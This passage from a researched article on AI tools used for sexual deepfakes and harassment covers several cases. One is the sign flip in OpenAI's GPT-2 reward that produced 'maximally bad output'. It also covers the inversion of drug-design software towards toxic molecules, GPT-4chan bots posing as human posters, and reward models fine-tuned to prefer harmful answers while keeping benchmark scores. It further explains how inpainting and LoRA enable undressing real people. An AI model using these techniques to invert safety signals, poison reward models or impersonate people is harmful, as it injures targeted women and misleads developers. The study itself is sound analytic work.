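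When VICE asked why the page still linked to MrDeepFakes, Chervoniy said the forum had the most complete guide, which its members had put together over years. His answer weakens the claim that any project could easily replace another. If good instructions took years to write, offering or withholding them affected how many people could use the software. He could also have copied the guide to a page outside a pornography site. Ajder, who had since become head of policy at a company making commercial deepfakes, called it "abhorrent" to associate the project with such sites.

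Petrov and colleagues mention harassment as a possible misuse near the start of their paper, but their passage on the program's broader impact covers only entertainment, the film industry and research on detection. DeepFaceLab's code became public in 2018, the year Reddit closed its forum over this misuse, so by 2020 the developers could have discussed it without having to predict it.

### The closure of MrDeepFakes

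MrDeepFakes lasted seven years and had about 12 million monthly users by late 2023. It closed in early May 2025, saying a "critical service provider" had permanently stopped working with it. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Days after the closure, Canadian and Danish journalists identified a Canadian pharmacist as a key figure behind the site. In September, an Australian court ordered a prolific former user to pay A$343,500.

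One developer whom Widder and colleagues interviewed had predicted that a ban would only drive the practice underground. Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who wrote *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what followed the closure. They tracked posts on 4chan and two other sites for 48 weeks, and used activity in the same sites' other pornographic sections to estimate what would have happened without the closure and the new law. Posts and requests for sexual fakes stayed at or above that estimate on all three sites, and the increases lasted.

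The two researchers conclude that the activity moved elsewhere instead of shrinking. They found that other sites grew, but they did not subtract what disappeared with MrDeepFakes, so the total could still have fallen. On one site the growth began before the House vote, so the closure cannot explain all of it. MrDeepFakes was also a smaller part of the trade than its reputation suggested. An earlier study counted 1,880 people posting there, while the section for fakes on one of the surviving sites had 12,151.

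## Scoring models run in reverse, 2019 to 2026

A face-swapping program's developers can easily imagine the harmful pictures it could make. Misuse of an insult classifier is harder to foresee because it outputs only numbers and its developers usually want to reduce abuse. But a harasser can invert the classifier and use the same numbers to find abuse.

Reversing the score doesn't reduce accuracy when there are only two categories. Programs often work with log odds instead of probabilities. If a classifier gives a sentence a 95% chance of being harmless, the log odds are ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Changing the sign gives exactly the log odds that the sentence is an insult, ln(0.05/0.95), or about −2.9.

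Besides filtering comments, a developer can use the score to rank several drafts from a language model and keep the best or the worst. Ranking requires no access to the language model's parameters. If 1% of a model's drafts are vile, a batch of 300 will include at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and the classifier can pick it out. Steering changes the language model so that most of its drafts score well.

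### The mathematics of a reversed reward

Researchers call a score that steers training a reward, and a model that produces one a reward model. Training has to keep the language model fluent while it pursues the reward, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the original model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a total that, in slightly simplified notation, is

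R(x) = r(x) − β · log(p(x)/p₀(x))

Here x is a text and r(x) is its reward. The original model writes x with probability p₀(x), and the tuned model writes it with probability p(x). The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Averaged over the tuned model's texts, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Training that makes the average of R as large as possible would end with

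p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the given power. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The reward mostly determines the probabilities when β is small, and increasing β keeps the model closer to its earlier behavior.

Take β = 1 and a model that can write only three texts.

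| Text | Original probability | Reward | After normal tuning | After tuning with the reward reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.90 | 1 | 96.4% | 53% |
| Rude | 0.09 | 0 | 3.5% | 14% |
| Vile | 0.01 | −3 | 0.02% | 32% |

For normal tuning, the three products are 0.90 × e¹ = 2.446, 0.09 × e⁰ = 0.09 and 0.01 × e⁻³ = 0.0005. Dividing each by their total, 2.537, gives the percentages. Reversing the sign of r changes the products to 0.331, 0.09 and 0.201, which total 0.622. The vile text rises from 1% of the output before tuning to almost a third.

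The friendly text remains the most likely, but only because it started out 90 times as likely as the vile one. Halving β to 0.5 would raise the vile text's probability to 95%. If the developers had given the vile text a reward of −1 instead of −3, reversal would have raised its probability only to 6%. Developers have good reason to give the worst content the lowest rewards, but this also means that content gains the most if the sign is reversed.

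An existing classifier can serve as the reward without modification. Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and used its log odds as r. When they removed the penalty, the model wrote cheerful but incoherent text, because nothing required coherence. A borrowed classifier is also a fairly crude guide. When people were asked to choose the more positive and happy writing, they preferred a model trained on human judgments to the one trained on the review classifier in 77% of cases.

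Steering can also work without a reward. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of how to make language models less abusive, describes further training of OpenAI's GPT-2 on documents that each began with a marker for toxic or nontoxic text. A developer who wants clean text starts with the nontoxic marker, but starting with the toxic marker prompts the same model for toxic text.

### OpenAI's sign error

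The best example of a reversed reward was an accident. In 2019 Ziegler and his colleagues at OpenAI were tuning GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. OpenAI was then releasing the model in stages because it feared misuse. Labellers picked the best of four possible continuations, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The researchers instructed the labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive.

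Then a change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The model quickly learned to write nothing but sexually explicit text, even when it was continuing an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. OpenAI's public summary, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

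Ziegler and colleagues write that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but that this bug also flipped the KL penalty. OpenAI has not published the exact details. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of an educational video, gives a plausible reconstruction in which the mistake affected both the penalty and the total that included it.

Reversing only the total gives −r(x) + β · log(p(x)/p₀(x)), which would reward the model for text that the labellers disliked, but also for text that the original model would hardly ever write. Gibberish would easily score highest. If the original model would produce some random string once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, a model that always produced it would score about 115 points at β = 1, while the vile text in the table scores 3 for its content.

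Reversing the penalty separately cancels the first reversal for that term and leaves −r(x) − β · log(p(x)/p₀(x)). The model still had to write ordinary English, but training now rewarded it for whatever the labellers had rated lowest. This is the same calculation as in the last column of the table. The output was sexual and not merely gloomy because the labellers, following their instructions, had rejected explicit text most firmly.

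Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker stop the production line, so that any labeller could halt training. This would probably have caught the bug, because people reading the output could see at once that something was wrong. It would not stop someone who reversed the sign on purpose and wanted the resulting output.

### The drug-discovery demonstration

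The best-known deliberate inversion comes from drug design, not harassment. In 2020 organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to speak about how others might misuse drug-design software. The company's Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins had been using animal toxicology data to steer their software, MegaSyn, away from dangerous side effects. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they decided to see what would happen if they steered it towards toxic molecules instead.

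The program generated 40,000 substances in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included known chemical weapons, and the software predicted that many of the new ones would be more toxic than an established nerve agent. Urbina said the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". He and Ekins were uneasy about having run the program at all, and they didn't narrow down the list or test anything on it. They and two co-authors published the demonstration in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022.

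The demonstration is good evidence that such software is easy to redirect, but weaker evidence that the result is dangerous. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found theory much easier than practice. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) still lists the gap between designing a molecule and being able to make it among the field's hard limits. Abusive text has no such gap, because it can be sent as soon as a model has written it.

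Urbina and colleagues proposed waiting lists that would require users to prove their credentials, and access through a company's servers with a cap on the number of molecules. These limits work only while the company keeps both its model and its scores private.

### Insulting labels in ImageNet

Even without being reversed, a classifier can demean people if some of its categories are insults. On 19 September 2019, Barber (2019) reported in *Wired* that Twitter users were posting photographs of themselves with labels from ImageNet Roulette, a website by the artist Trevor Paglen and the AI researcher Kate Crawford. Some labels were dull, such as "face", but others described people as rape suspects or debtors, and some were offensive racial terms.

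ImageNet is one of the most widely used collections of labelled pictures, and is normally used to train software that recognises objects. For the website *ImageNet Roulette*, Paglen and Crawford trained a classifier only on its pictures of people. The site's explanation lists 2,833 sub-categories of "person", covering race, profession, economic status and morality. The largest was "gal", with 1,664 pictures. *Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2019) describes a picture of a smiling woman in a bikini labelled "slattern, slut, slovenly woman, trollop" and one of a young man drinking beer labelled "alcoholic".

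The classifier applied these judgments to new faces. Smithsonian Magazine reported that Tabong Kima, a 24-year-old African-American man, uploaded a picture of himself and a friend and got the label "wrongdoer, offender". Goriunova, writing about how machines categorise people, cites a *Guardian* journalist whom the site labelled with a racist slur.

Paglen and Crawford foresaw these results and wanted them. In *ImageNet Roulette*, Paglen calls the project a provocation that let people see the cruel and absurd categories inside a standard training set. The provocation worked, at least on the dataset. Within days, in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, Ruiz (2019) reported that ImageNet would remove 600,000 pictures of people. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) note that its people categories have since changed. Paglen took the website offline, and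 the work now exists only in museums and galleries.

Barber also pointed out that developers rarely used the vast majority of the tags for people, so ordinary products trained on ImageNet were presumably much less insulting. Many people who shared their labels had uploaded their own photographs. But the site also labelled a picture of John F. Kennedy "politician", so a user could have submitted a classmate's photograph and shared the result.

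### GPT-4chan

In January 2020, Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues released 134.5 million 4chan posts with their paper *Raiders of the Lost Kek*. The posts were made between June 2016 and November 2019 on the "Politically Incorrect" board, or /pol/, which is notorious for racism and conspiracy theories. The researchers gave each post seven scores between 0 and 1 from Perspective, a Google service that rates text for qualities such as toxicity, insult and profanity. They expected other researchers to use the collection to study online hate and to train classifiers that recognise it.

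"Raiders of the Lost Kek", the 2020 paper that released the dataset of 4chan posts, warned readers that the material was hateful. Its ethics discussion covered the risk that someone might identify the anonymous posters, but not the risk that someone might train a model to imitate them. That risk was foreseeable, because OpenAI had published its work on fine-tuning GPT-2 four months earlier. The dataset also made such a model much easier to build. 4chan deletes threads about a week after they become inactive, so someone starting in 2022 could not have collected the older posts from the site itself.

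Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, built the imitator by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-weight language model, on the collection. He called it GPT-4chan. This inversion was simpler than OpenAI's accident because imitating the posts requires neither the Perspective scores nor a reward. In the formula, fine-tuning on millions of hateful posts directly raises p₀ for hateful text.

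Kilcher then let bots running the model post on /pol/ without telling its users. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) reported that the bots used racial slurs and joined in antisemitic threads. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reported that ten bots wrote about 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, or 10% of everything on the board. Many users took the bots for people. Some suspected a government agent or a team, partly because one poster seemed to be posting everywhere at once.

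Users finally recognized the bots by their empty posts. Real users often post a picture without any words, and the model had learned to leave the text blank but could not attach a picture. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, writes that after users detected the bots, Kilcher adjusted them and sent them back in. Users went on accusing each other of being bots after he had removed them for good.

On 3 June 2022 Kilcher published a video about the experiment and put the trained model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. His documentation said the model would very likely produce hate speech and strongly advised against deploying it without strict limits, although he had already deployed it that way. According to The Gradient (2022), people downloaded it more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face disabled access, and several of them offered copies elsewhere. Hundreds of researchers and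 developers later signed a statement condemning the deployment.

Kilcher called the bots a prank and said foul language and bots were to be expected on /pol/. He asked his critics to name one concrete harm that GPT-4chan had caused, or was likely to cause, and that an older model could not cause. The Gradient argued that this missed the point, and compared his request to releasing a malware kit and announcing a few days later that nobody had yet shown any damage.

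The more serious disagreement was about how much the release helped other people build similar bots. Kilcher argued that he had withheld the posting code, and that most websites require a login, which would stop a bot like his. The Gradient replied that the rest of the work was hard for people without AI experience, and that a finished model would make it easier to build bots aimed at particular people or groups. The project had taken Kilcher about three months, and anyone who downloaded the model could skip most of that time, which supports The Gradient's argument.

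He also defended the release as useful for research, and that defence has some merit. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers mixed 4chan posts into the training text of small language models. The models became easier to steer away from toxic language as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%. Beyond that the benefit shrank, though the models still did better than one trained on clean text alone. Learning more about abuse apparently makes a model better at avoiding it, and someone could presumably use what the model has learned to steer it toward abuse instead.

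However, none of this required releasing the model to everyone. Kilcher had asked researchers to contact him for logs of the bots' conversations, and he could have shared the model the same way. He spoke to Hugging Face before the release, but the site had no way yet to restrict who could download a model. Hugging Face built one in a hurry after the complaints began.

### Reward models that learned to prefer harm

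OpenAI's bug was in the code that used a reward model, but Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, changed the preferences of reward models themselves. They fine-tuned two open-weight reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers to questions in a single field, either medicine or finance. Each pair contained a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one, with the harmful one labeled as better.

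They tested the models on 799 new pairs from a different language model, covering eight fields that also included law, sport and home repairs. Before the extra training, one of the reward models, built on Meta's Llama, scored the harmful answer higher in none of the pairs. It did so in 87.6% of them after training on medicine and in 97.6% after training on finance (the paper elsewhere gives 95.5%). A control version, trained to score the politer of two sound medical answers higher, favoured the harmful answer in 9.5% of pairs. Fine-tuning therefore made the model slightly more likely to favour harmful answers even when the training labels were harmless, but the harmful labels caused most of the increase.

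A reward model scores each answer by converting it into a list of numbers and taking a weighted sum of them. Puri and Prakash found that the harmful training made the lists for sound and harmful answers more alike, reducing the angle between them from 27.6 degrees to 3.5. The politeness training had much the same effect, but only the harmful training also turned the lists for harmful answers towards the direction that produces a high reward.

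The altered model's overall score on a standard benchmark fell by only about five points, from 83.8, so it still scored higher than the unaltered version of the other reward model. A developer who downloaded it and looked only at that score would have little reason to be suspicious. The benchmark's safety score was a better warning sign, falling 11 points for the version trained on medicine.

The reversal was also less complete than the headline percentages suggest. The original model scored sound answers an average of 37 points higher than harmful ones, while the altered versions scored harmful answers only about 3 points higher. A language model trained on such a reward might still change a lot, since developers can rescale rewards before training, as Ziegler and colleagues did. The altered versions scored the harmful answer higher in only 17% and 37% of pairs when the questions were broad,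 such as what someone would do as ruler of the world.

Developers often download reward models and use them unchanged, so one tampered file could affect several language models. The harm in this experiment was bad advice, though, which a model can give without singling anyone out.

### The lack of named targets

Nobody in these cases reversed a score to torment a particular person. OpenAI's inversion was a mistake, the drug and reward-model experiments were demonstrations, ImageNet Roulette was a protest, and Kilcher's bots posted to a whole message board. The cases show that inversion is easy, but not how often harassers use it, if they do at all.

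The targeted abuse in the GPT-4chan affair came from people. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, criticised Kilcher for experimenting on users without their consent. Transphobic and other hateful messages followed, which Kilcher condemned. The Gradient's account links the messages to the public argument and does not suggest that the bot wrote any.

Harassers may have had little use for a reversed classifier. Most people can write a cruel message without help, but few could have made a convincing fake nude by hand. A classifier's score is more useful to someone who wants thousands of different messages, or who wants to choose the one most likely to hurt. Such cases would also be hard to recognise, because an insult that a classifier picked out of a thousand drafts looks like any other, whereas a woman who finds a fake nude of herself knows that somebody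 used software to make it.

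## Open image models and undressing services, 2022 to 2026

In August 2022 the London company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that turns a written description into a picture. Unlike DeepNude, which could alter only one kind of photograph in one way, Stable Diffusion could draw almost anything, and people with a good home computer could retrain it. Illustrators, advertisers and people who wanted sexual pictures of women they knew all began using such models.

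### How a diffusion model makes a picture

When developers spoil a training picture with noise, they mix the two in a chosen proportion. For the brightness of a single pixel, the mixture is

x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

Here x₀ is the original brightness, ε is a random number, and a sets how much of the picture survives, from 1 for a clean picture to 0 for pure noise. The model receives the noisy picture and its caption and estimates ε. Suppose x₀ is 0.8, a is 0.25 and ε is −1. The noisy value is then 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866 × 1 = −0.466. If the model estimates the noise correctly, the software can reverse the calculation to recover the original brightness, (−0.466 + 0.866)/0.5 = 0.8.

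The model can estimate which part of a noisy picture is noise because it uses the whole picture, and training on millions of others has taught it to tell an edge or an eye from random speckle. Nobody could do this from a single pixel. The estimate is rough when the noise is heavy, so generation takes many small steps, with a new estimate at each. If the software starts from pure noise, there is no original to recover, and the steps produce a new picture that resembles the training pictures.

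The written description steers the process. At each step, the software makes one estimate with the description and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. The description "a lighthouse in fog" therefore pulls every step towards pictures with similar captions.

Stable Diffusion runs these steps on a compressed copy of the picture. A picture 512 pixels square contains 786,432 numbers, and the compressed copy contains 16,384, or 48 times fewer. This reduction made it practical to run the model on home computers.

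### Photo repair and undressing

To repair a scratched photograph, a user marks the scratch, and the inpainting software fills only that region with noise. At each step, the software keeps the rest of the photograph unchanged, so the model has to generate something that fits. It can continue a jawline across the gap and match the light on the cheek.

The process works the same way whatever the marked region originally showed. If someone marks a dress instead of a scratch, the model generates an invented body to match the visible face, pose and skin, much as DeepNude did.

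A digitally undressed photograph can be convincing and hard to detect because most of the picture is real. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Chi Cui and two colleagues found that a leading commercial detector often missed these images, so they trained a separate one.

Developers can't stop inpainting from being used to undress people in pictures by changing the method. They can only choose which pictures to train on, which uploads and results to block, and whether to let users run the software where nobody can block anything.

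### Teaching a model one person's face

Stable Diffusion could draw a convincing woman in 2022, but it could draw a particular woman only if many captioned pictures of her had been in its training data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) removed that limit. One part of a model might be a grid of numbers, W, with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all one million numbers. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two much thinner grids:

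W′ = W + B · A

If B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, training has to set only 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the million. The add-on file contains those numbers.

The add-on can learn a person's likeness from 20 photographs because the original model has already learned what faces, bodies, fabrics and daylight look like. The clothes and backgrounds differ between photographs while the person stays the same, so the add-on mostly stores her appearance and ties it to a name. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that some of the most popular likeness files were trained on about 200 pictures, but many used as few as 20. One tutorial put the training time at 15 minutes.

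A user can then combine the name with anything else the model can draw. The add-on need not contain anything sexual. Even if all 20 photographs come from a family holiday, the model will still draw a nude body, because it learned about bodies from pictures of other people.

### What Stability AI expected

Stability AI's documentation for the first public version of its image model listed impersonating people without their consent as a misuse. It also listed sexual content made without the consent of "the people who might see it", wording that protects the viewer rather than the woman in the picture. The software included a filter for explicit images, but people running the model on their own computers could remove it.

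Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, said in 2022 that he expected harmful uses to be a very small percentage of the total, and that users were responsible for behaving ethically and legally. He may have been right about the percentage, but a small percentage of a very large number of pictures can still mean many victims. DeepNude had already shown in 2019 that people wanted undressing software and that its makers could not recall it once copies were circulating.

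In November 2022, the company changed its approach and filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2.0. Mostaque reasoned that an open model should not be able to draw both children and nudity, since users could combine them. Ding and colleagues note that researchers have found pornography, intimate images published without consent and known child sexual abuse material in large general-purpose image collections, including LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training images.

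Many users were angry, calling the new version censored and complaining that it drew people badly. The filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and about two weeks later Stability loosened it for version 2.1. Other users stayed with the older model. Around the end of 2024, when Hawkins and colleagues did their research, people were still downloading version 1.5 from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, so releasing a safer version had not ended use of the older one. The download counts do not explain why people preferred version 1.5, and most of the downloads presumably had nothing to do with nudity.

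Better filtering of training data would not stop other people from fine-tuning a model on the material its developers left out. The developers of Wan, an open-weight video model, reported removing all inappropriate content from its training data, yet Cui and colleagues attributed 66.5% of the sexual videos they collected to Wan. Fine-tuning takes some skill, but one person can do it and share the result for everyone else to download.

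### Likeness models on Civitai

Many of those results ended up on Civitai, a site for sharing image models that opened in November 2022. Hawkins and colleagues collected the descriptions of every model there tagged "Celebrity", which uploaders used for likenesses of real people. They found 34,439 models, which together had almost 15 million downloads, and four in five had a LoRA tag. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released an open-weight image model called Flux, and reached almost 2,400 that December.

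"Celebrity" was a loose term. More than 1,000 of the models had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers. The researchers also hand-checked a separate set of 15,349 popular Stable Diffusion and Flux models from Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that 2,083 imitated a real person, and 96% of those imitated a woman.

It is harder to say how many people used the models for SNCII. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any pictures, so they inferred the models' purpose from names, tags and descriptions. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy" but only 0.2% had the tag "nude". The "sexy" figure may include models meant for swimsuit pictures. The "nude" figure almost certainly understates how many models were meant for nude pictures, because uploaders who advertised a nude likeness would have been admitting to breaking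 the site's rules.

Civitai prohibited showing real people in a "mature or suggestive context", but it applied this rule only to the pictures on its pages. It allowed models that could produce such pictures if their sample pictures were decent. This left a gap, because a LoRA file trained on holiday photographs can have innocent samples and still produce suggestive pictures. Hugging Face's policy forbade publishing content without the consent of the people represented, but the researchers still found almost 200 likeness models there.

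Civitai also let users offer rewards, which it called bounties, for models they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counted 289 requests for likenesses of women, 31 for men and one for a non-binary person. Only 23 of the requests for women were openly sexual, but a harmless description is weak evidence of how the buyer used the file.

Money does not seem to have been the main motive for uploading the likeness models. Hawkins and colleagues put total tips for all the "Celebrity" models at roughly $1,500. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared a single model, but one had shared 975, so the researchers suggested that banning a small group of users could slow the supply.

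In May 2025, after hosting models of real people for two and a half years, Civitai banned them under pressure from payment companies. By then, many of the files were already on other sites. Cui and colleagues followed links on 4chan to 1,451 openly sexual add-ons and other retrained models, and 98.7% of the links led to a single archive. Nearly all the models in that archive had come from Civitai or Hugging Face, and 63% had been deleted from the original site at least once. A ban can still reduce the number of new models and make existing ones harder to find.

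### Undressing as a business

People who did not want to install software could pay a nudify service. In July 2024, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues went through 20 such websites page by page, as a new customer would, for *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025). They uploaded no photographs, so their results describe what the sites advertised, not how well the services worked. Many of the sites mentioned building on open-source models.

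Nineteen of the 20 services specialised in undressing women. Eighteen offered automatic undressing, and nine could place the person in a sexual scene. At the cheapest paid level, a picture cost 31 cents on average and 6 cents at the lowest, so 1,000 pictures could cost $60. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an average price of $87.50 for a custom video on MrDeepFakes.

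Eight of the sites undressed a photograph for free but blurred the result or put a large watermark on it, then charged for a clean copy. DeepNude had used the same sales method in 2019.

None of the 20 sites checked whether the pictured person had consented. Seven told users, either during an age check or before they generated anything, that they needed that person's permission. Three more mentioned this only in their terms of service, and the other ten did not mention it there. Gibson and colleagues point out that pornography companies already verify performers' ages and identities, so a service that wanted only consenting subjects could copy their methods, although it would then hold many sensitive documents.

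Kaylee Williams, a doctoral candidate at Columbia Journalism School, studied the features and policies of 29 AI undressing apps. According to *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps* (Bernard, 2025), she started with 101 apps and, for legal and ethical reasons, excluded those that did not require users and subjects to be adults. Her sample therefore probably makes the industry's policies look better than they are.

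All 29 apps could undress women, but only 12 could undress men. The others gave a man in a photograph female anatomy, presumably because their makers had trained the models mostly on images of women. One app called its feature for men the "gay section", which suggests its makers assumed every customer was male. All but one had a privacy policy, in which the makers typically promised customers that their pictures would not stay on the server for long. Almost half had some procedure for requesting removal, but a woman can use it only if she knows the picture exists and which app produced it.

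Both studies found that the services rewarded customers for recruiting others. About two thirds of the apps Williams studied gave discounts or credits for referrals. Eight of the sites Gibson studied had affiliate schemes, and the six that published their terms offered 25% to 50% of the revenue from new customers. Five also sold other businesses access to their models. A new nudify service could therefore open with little more than a web page and a subscription to an existing service, which helps explain why closing individual sites achieves so little.

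The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, published the most recent count in *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). It found 181 websites with about 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The company Graphika had counted 24 million for 34 providers in one month of 2023. The two figures cannot be used to calculate a growth rate, because the later count covers five times as many sites and probably includes many people who visited more than one.

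The institute's list was also broader than Gibson's. It included face-swap and general editing sites that were not mainly for undressing but appeared to lack safeguards against it, so some of the 40 million may have come for other reasons. Of the 163 sites accessible from Britain, only two verified that users were adults, 61 asked them to click a button, and 100 did nothing.

Just over half of the 161 million visits to the ten busiest sites in three months were direct, and a quarter came from unpaid search results, according to the institute's traffic data. These figures suggest that people reach the sites in more ordinary ways than through forums such as 4chan and Reddit, which researchers used to describe as the way into this trade. Social networks supplied only 3.6% of visits, or 5.8 million, led by YouTube with 1.8 million. Direct visits can include people who followed a link in a private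 message, so the share from personal recommendation may be larger than the data show.

A closer analysis of 28 busy sites found at least 12 groups of domains, each apparently run by a single operator. One large service had company registrations in England and Belize and terms of service governed by Estonian law. Some checkout pages appeared to take normal card payments but settled them in cryptocurrency, which makes it harder for card companies to notice what the payments are for.

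The industry also depends on a few ordinary suppliers. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages, served about 58% of the 181 domains, though the institute stresses that there is no suggestion that Cloudflare knew. If a handful of such companies acted, they could disrupt much of the trade, but operators can quickly move to another supplier.

### Are most targets now private people?

From late January to early March 2026, Cui and colleagues collected 80,366 posts from 4chan's "Adult Requests" board, where people post a photograph and ask others to undress the person in it. They identified 24,105 sexual fakes, about a third of which were videos, and classified 55.8% as depicting non-celebrities. In their abstract, they compare this with "only 4.7% in prior studies" and conclude that the practice has spread from public figures to people in users' own social circles.

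The 4.7% figure is doubtful because the abstract gives no source for it and the rest of the paper does not repeat it. Han and colleagues, who studied MrDeepFakes in late 2023, report that 95.3% of the people they investigated were women. That leaves 4.7% who were not, so someone may have mistaken a figure about gender for one about fame.

MrDeepFakes allowed videos only of celebrities, whom it defined partly by follower counts, such as 100,000 on Instagram, but it did not enforce the rule. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people with the most videos on the site. They found that 271 of them, or 14%, fell far short of the site's definition, and 29 had no online presence that the researchers could find. Private people were probably more common among those with fewer videos, which would make the share for the whole site higher than 14%. However, some targets may have deleted their accounts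 after the videos appeared, which would make the 14% an overestimate.

The 55.8% figure also has problems. Cui and colleagues used an AI model to decide who was famous, told it to answer "celebrity" only when very confident, and measured its accuracy at 88% on 100 pictures. If every mistake had been a celebrity classified as unknown, the true share of private people would be about 44%. The figure also counts files rather than people. Celebrities appeared in about four files each on average, and the researchers describe the private people as spread across far more targets, so counting people would probably give a higher private share.

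The definitions also differ, which makes the contrast stronger. Cui and colleagues counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers as a celebrity, so an influencer with 50,000 would be a celebrity in their study but a private person under MrDeepFakes' Instagram rule.

The biggest difficulty in determining who is targeted is that the answer depends on the venue. On MrDeepFakes, people uploaded videos for an audience, and famous faces attract viewers. On the 4chan board, people request what they want, and 74.75% of the 16,876 requests were for private people. Some people who fulfilled requests there refused to do celebrities. In 2025, Medeiros and colleagues found users in a different part of 4chan trading likeness files of 141 famous women. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* describes another large forum that allows fakes only of people who meet a test of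 notoriety, so a researcher who studied that forum in 2026 could report that nearly all targets were still famous.

The two studies can't show how much the targets changed between 2023 and 2026. Comparisons within the 4chan data are more useful because the venue is the same. Private people made up 60.3% of the targets in videos and 53.5% in still images. Makers could usually produce a video from one photograph, while celebrity add-ons were widely available for still images. SDXL, the most common base model for those add-ons, accounted for 36.4% of the fully generated pictures of celebrities but only 18.2% of those of private people. This fits the explanation that private people become easier targets when a tool needs fewer photographs, though the difference between videos and images is modest.

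Large numbers of private people are now targets on the board. Cui and colleagues could match only 22.6% of requests with a result, but those matches included 2,740 requests for private people in 41 days. Sixty-one people who posted under a name produced a fifth of all the fakes, and one of them made 780. Some told requesters they had a better chance of being chosen if they gave the woman's name and their relationship to her, which makes the fake picture a form of doxxing as well.

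Requesters sometimes explained what they wanted the pictures for. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found one person asking for images of a teacher to get her fired. Another wanted to leak a fake into a woman's group chat while she was "at the peak of her instability". Both plainly wanted the images for harassment, though their posts do not show how common such motives are.

### The people in the pictures

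Gibson and colleagues cite research in which victims of image-based abuse describe it as something done to their bodies, and note that employers may turn away women if a search for their names brings up sexual fakes. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say victims can also face extortion and stalking, since the images often circulate with identifying details.

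Survey estimates of how many people this happens to vary widely. In research published in 2024, Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2% said they had been victims of synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery. Indicator's *synthetic non consensual intimate imagery* cites a March 2025 survey by Thorn, a child protection organisation, in which 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had targeted them with deepfake nudes. Indicator estimates that this is about a million teenagers. In Spain, one in five young people told Save the Children that they had been targeted this way before they turned 18, according to an Indicator investigation excerpted in beSpacific's *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*.

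These figures do not form a trend because they cover different ages, countries and questions. They also depend on people knowing about the pictures. Cui and colleagues found that fakes of private people rarely left the thread where they first appeared, so many targets may never find out. Other common statistics are looser measures. Hawkins and colleagues cite one finding that 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, but a single incident can account for hundreds of those answers.

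The best-known victim is the singer Taylor Swift. In January 2024, AI-made sexual images of her spread on X, where one post drew more than 45 million views before the site removed it after about 17 hours. X then blocked searches for her name for about two days. People had reportedly made some of the images with a Microsoft image generator, a closed product with filters, and Microsoft tightened its safeguards afterwards. Both closed and open-weight models can therefore be misused this way, but a company that runs its own model can at least change it after an incident.

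In November 2023, Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, received an anonymous tip that a pupil was making AI nudes of classmates. The school did not tell the police, who did not begin investigating until mid-2024. They found pictures of at least 59 girls. The head of the school and the president of its board left in November 2024 after parents threatened to sue, and prosecutors charged two boys in December.

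## Cloned voices, impersonating chatbots and AI agents, 2023 to 2026

By 2023, software that could already copy a private person's face could also imitate their voice from a minute of recorded speech, and a chatbot could pose as them using a page of written details.

### How voice cloning works

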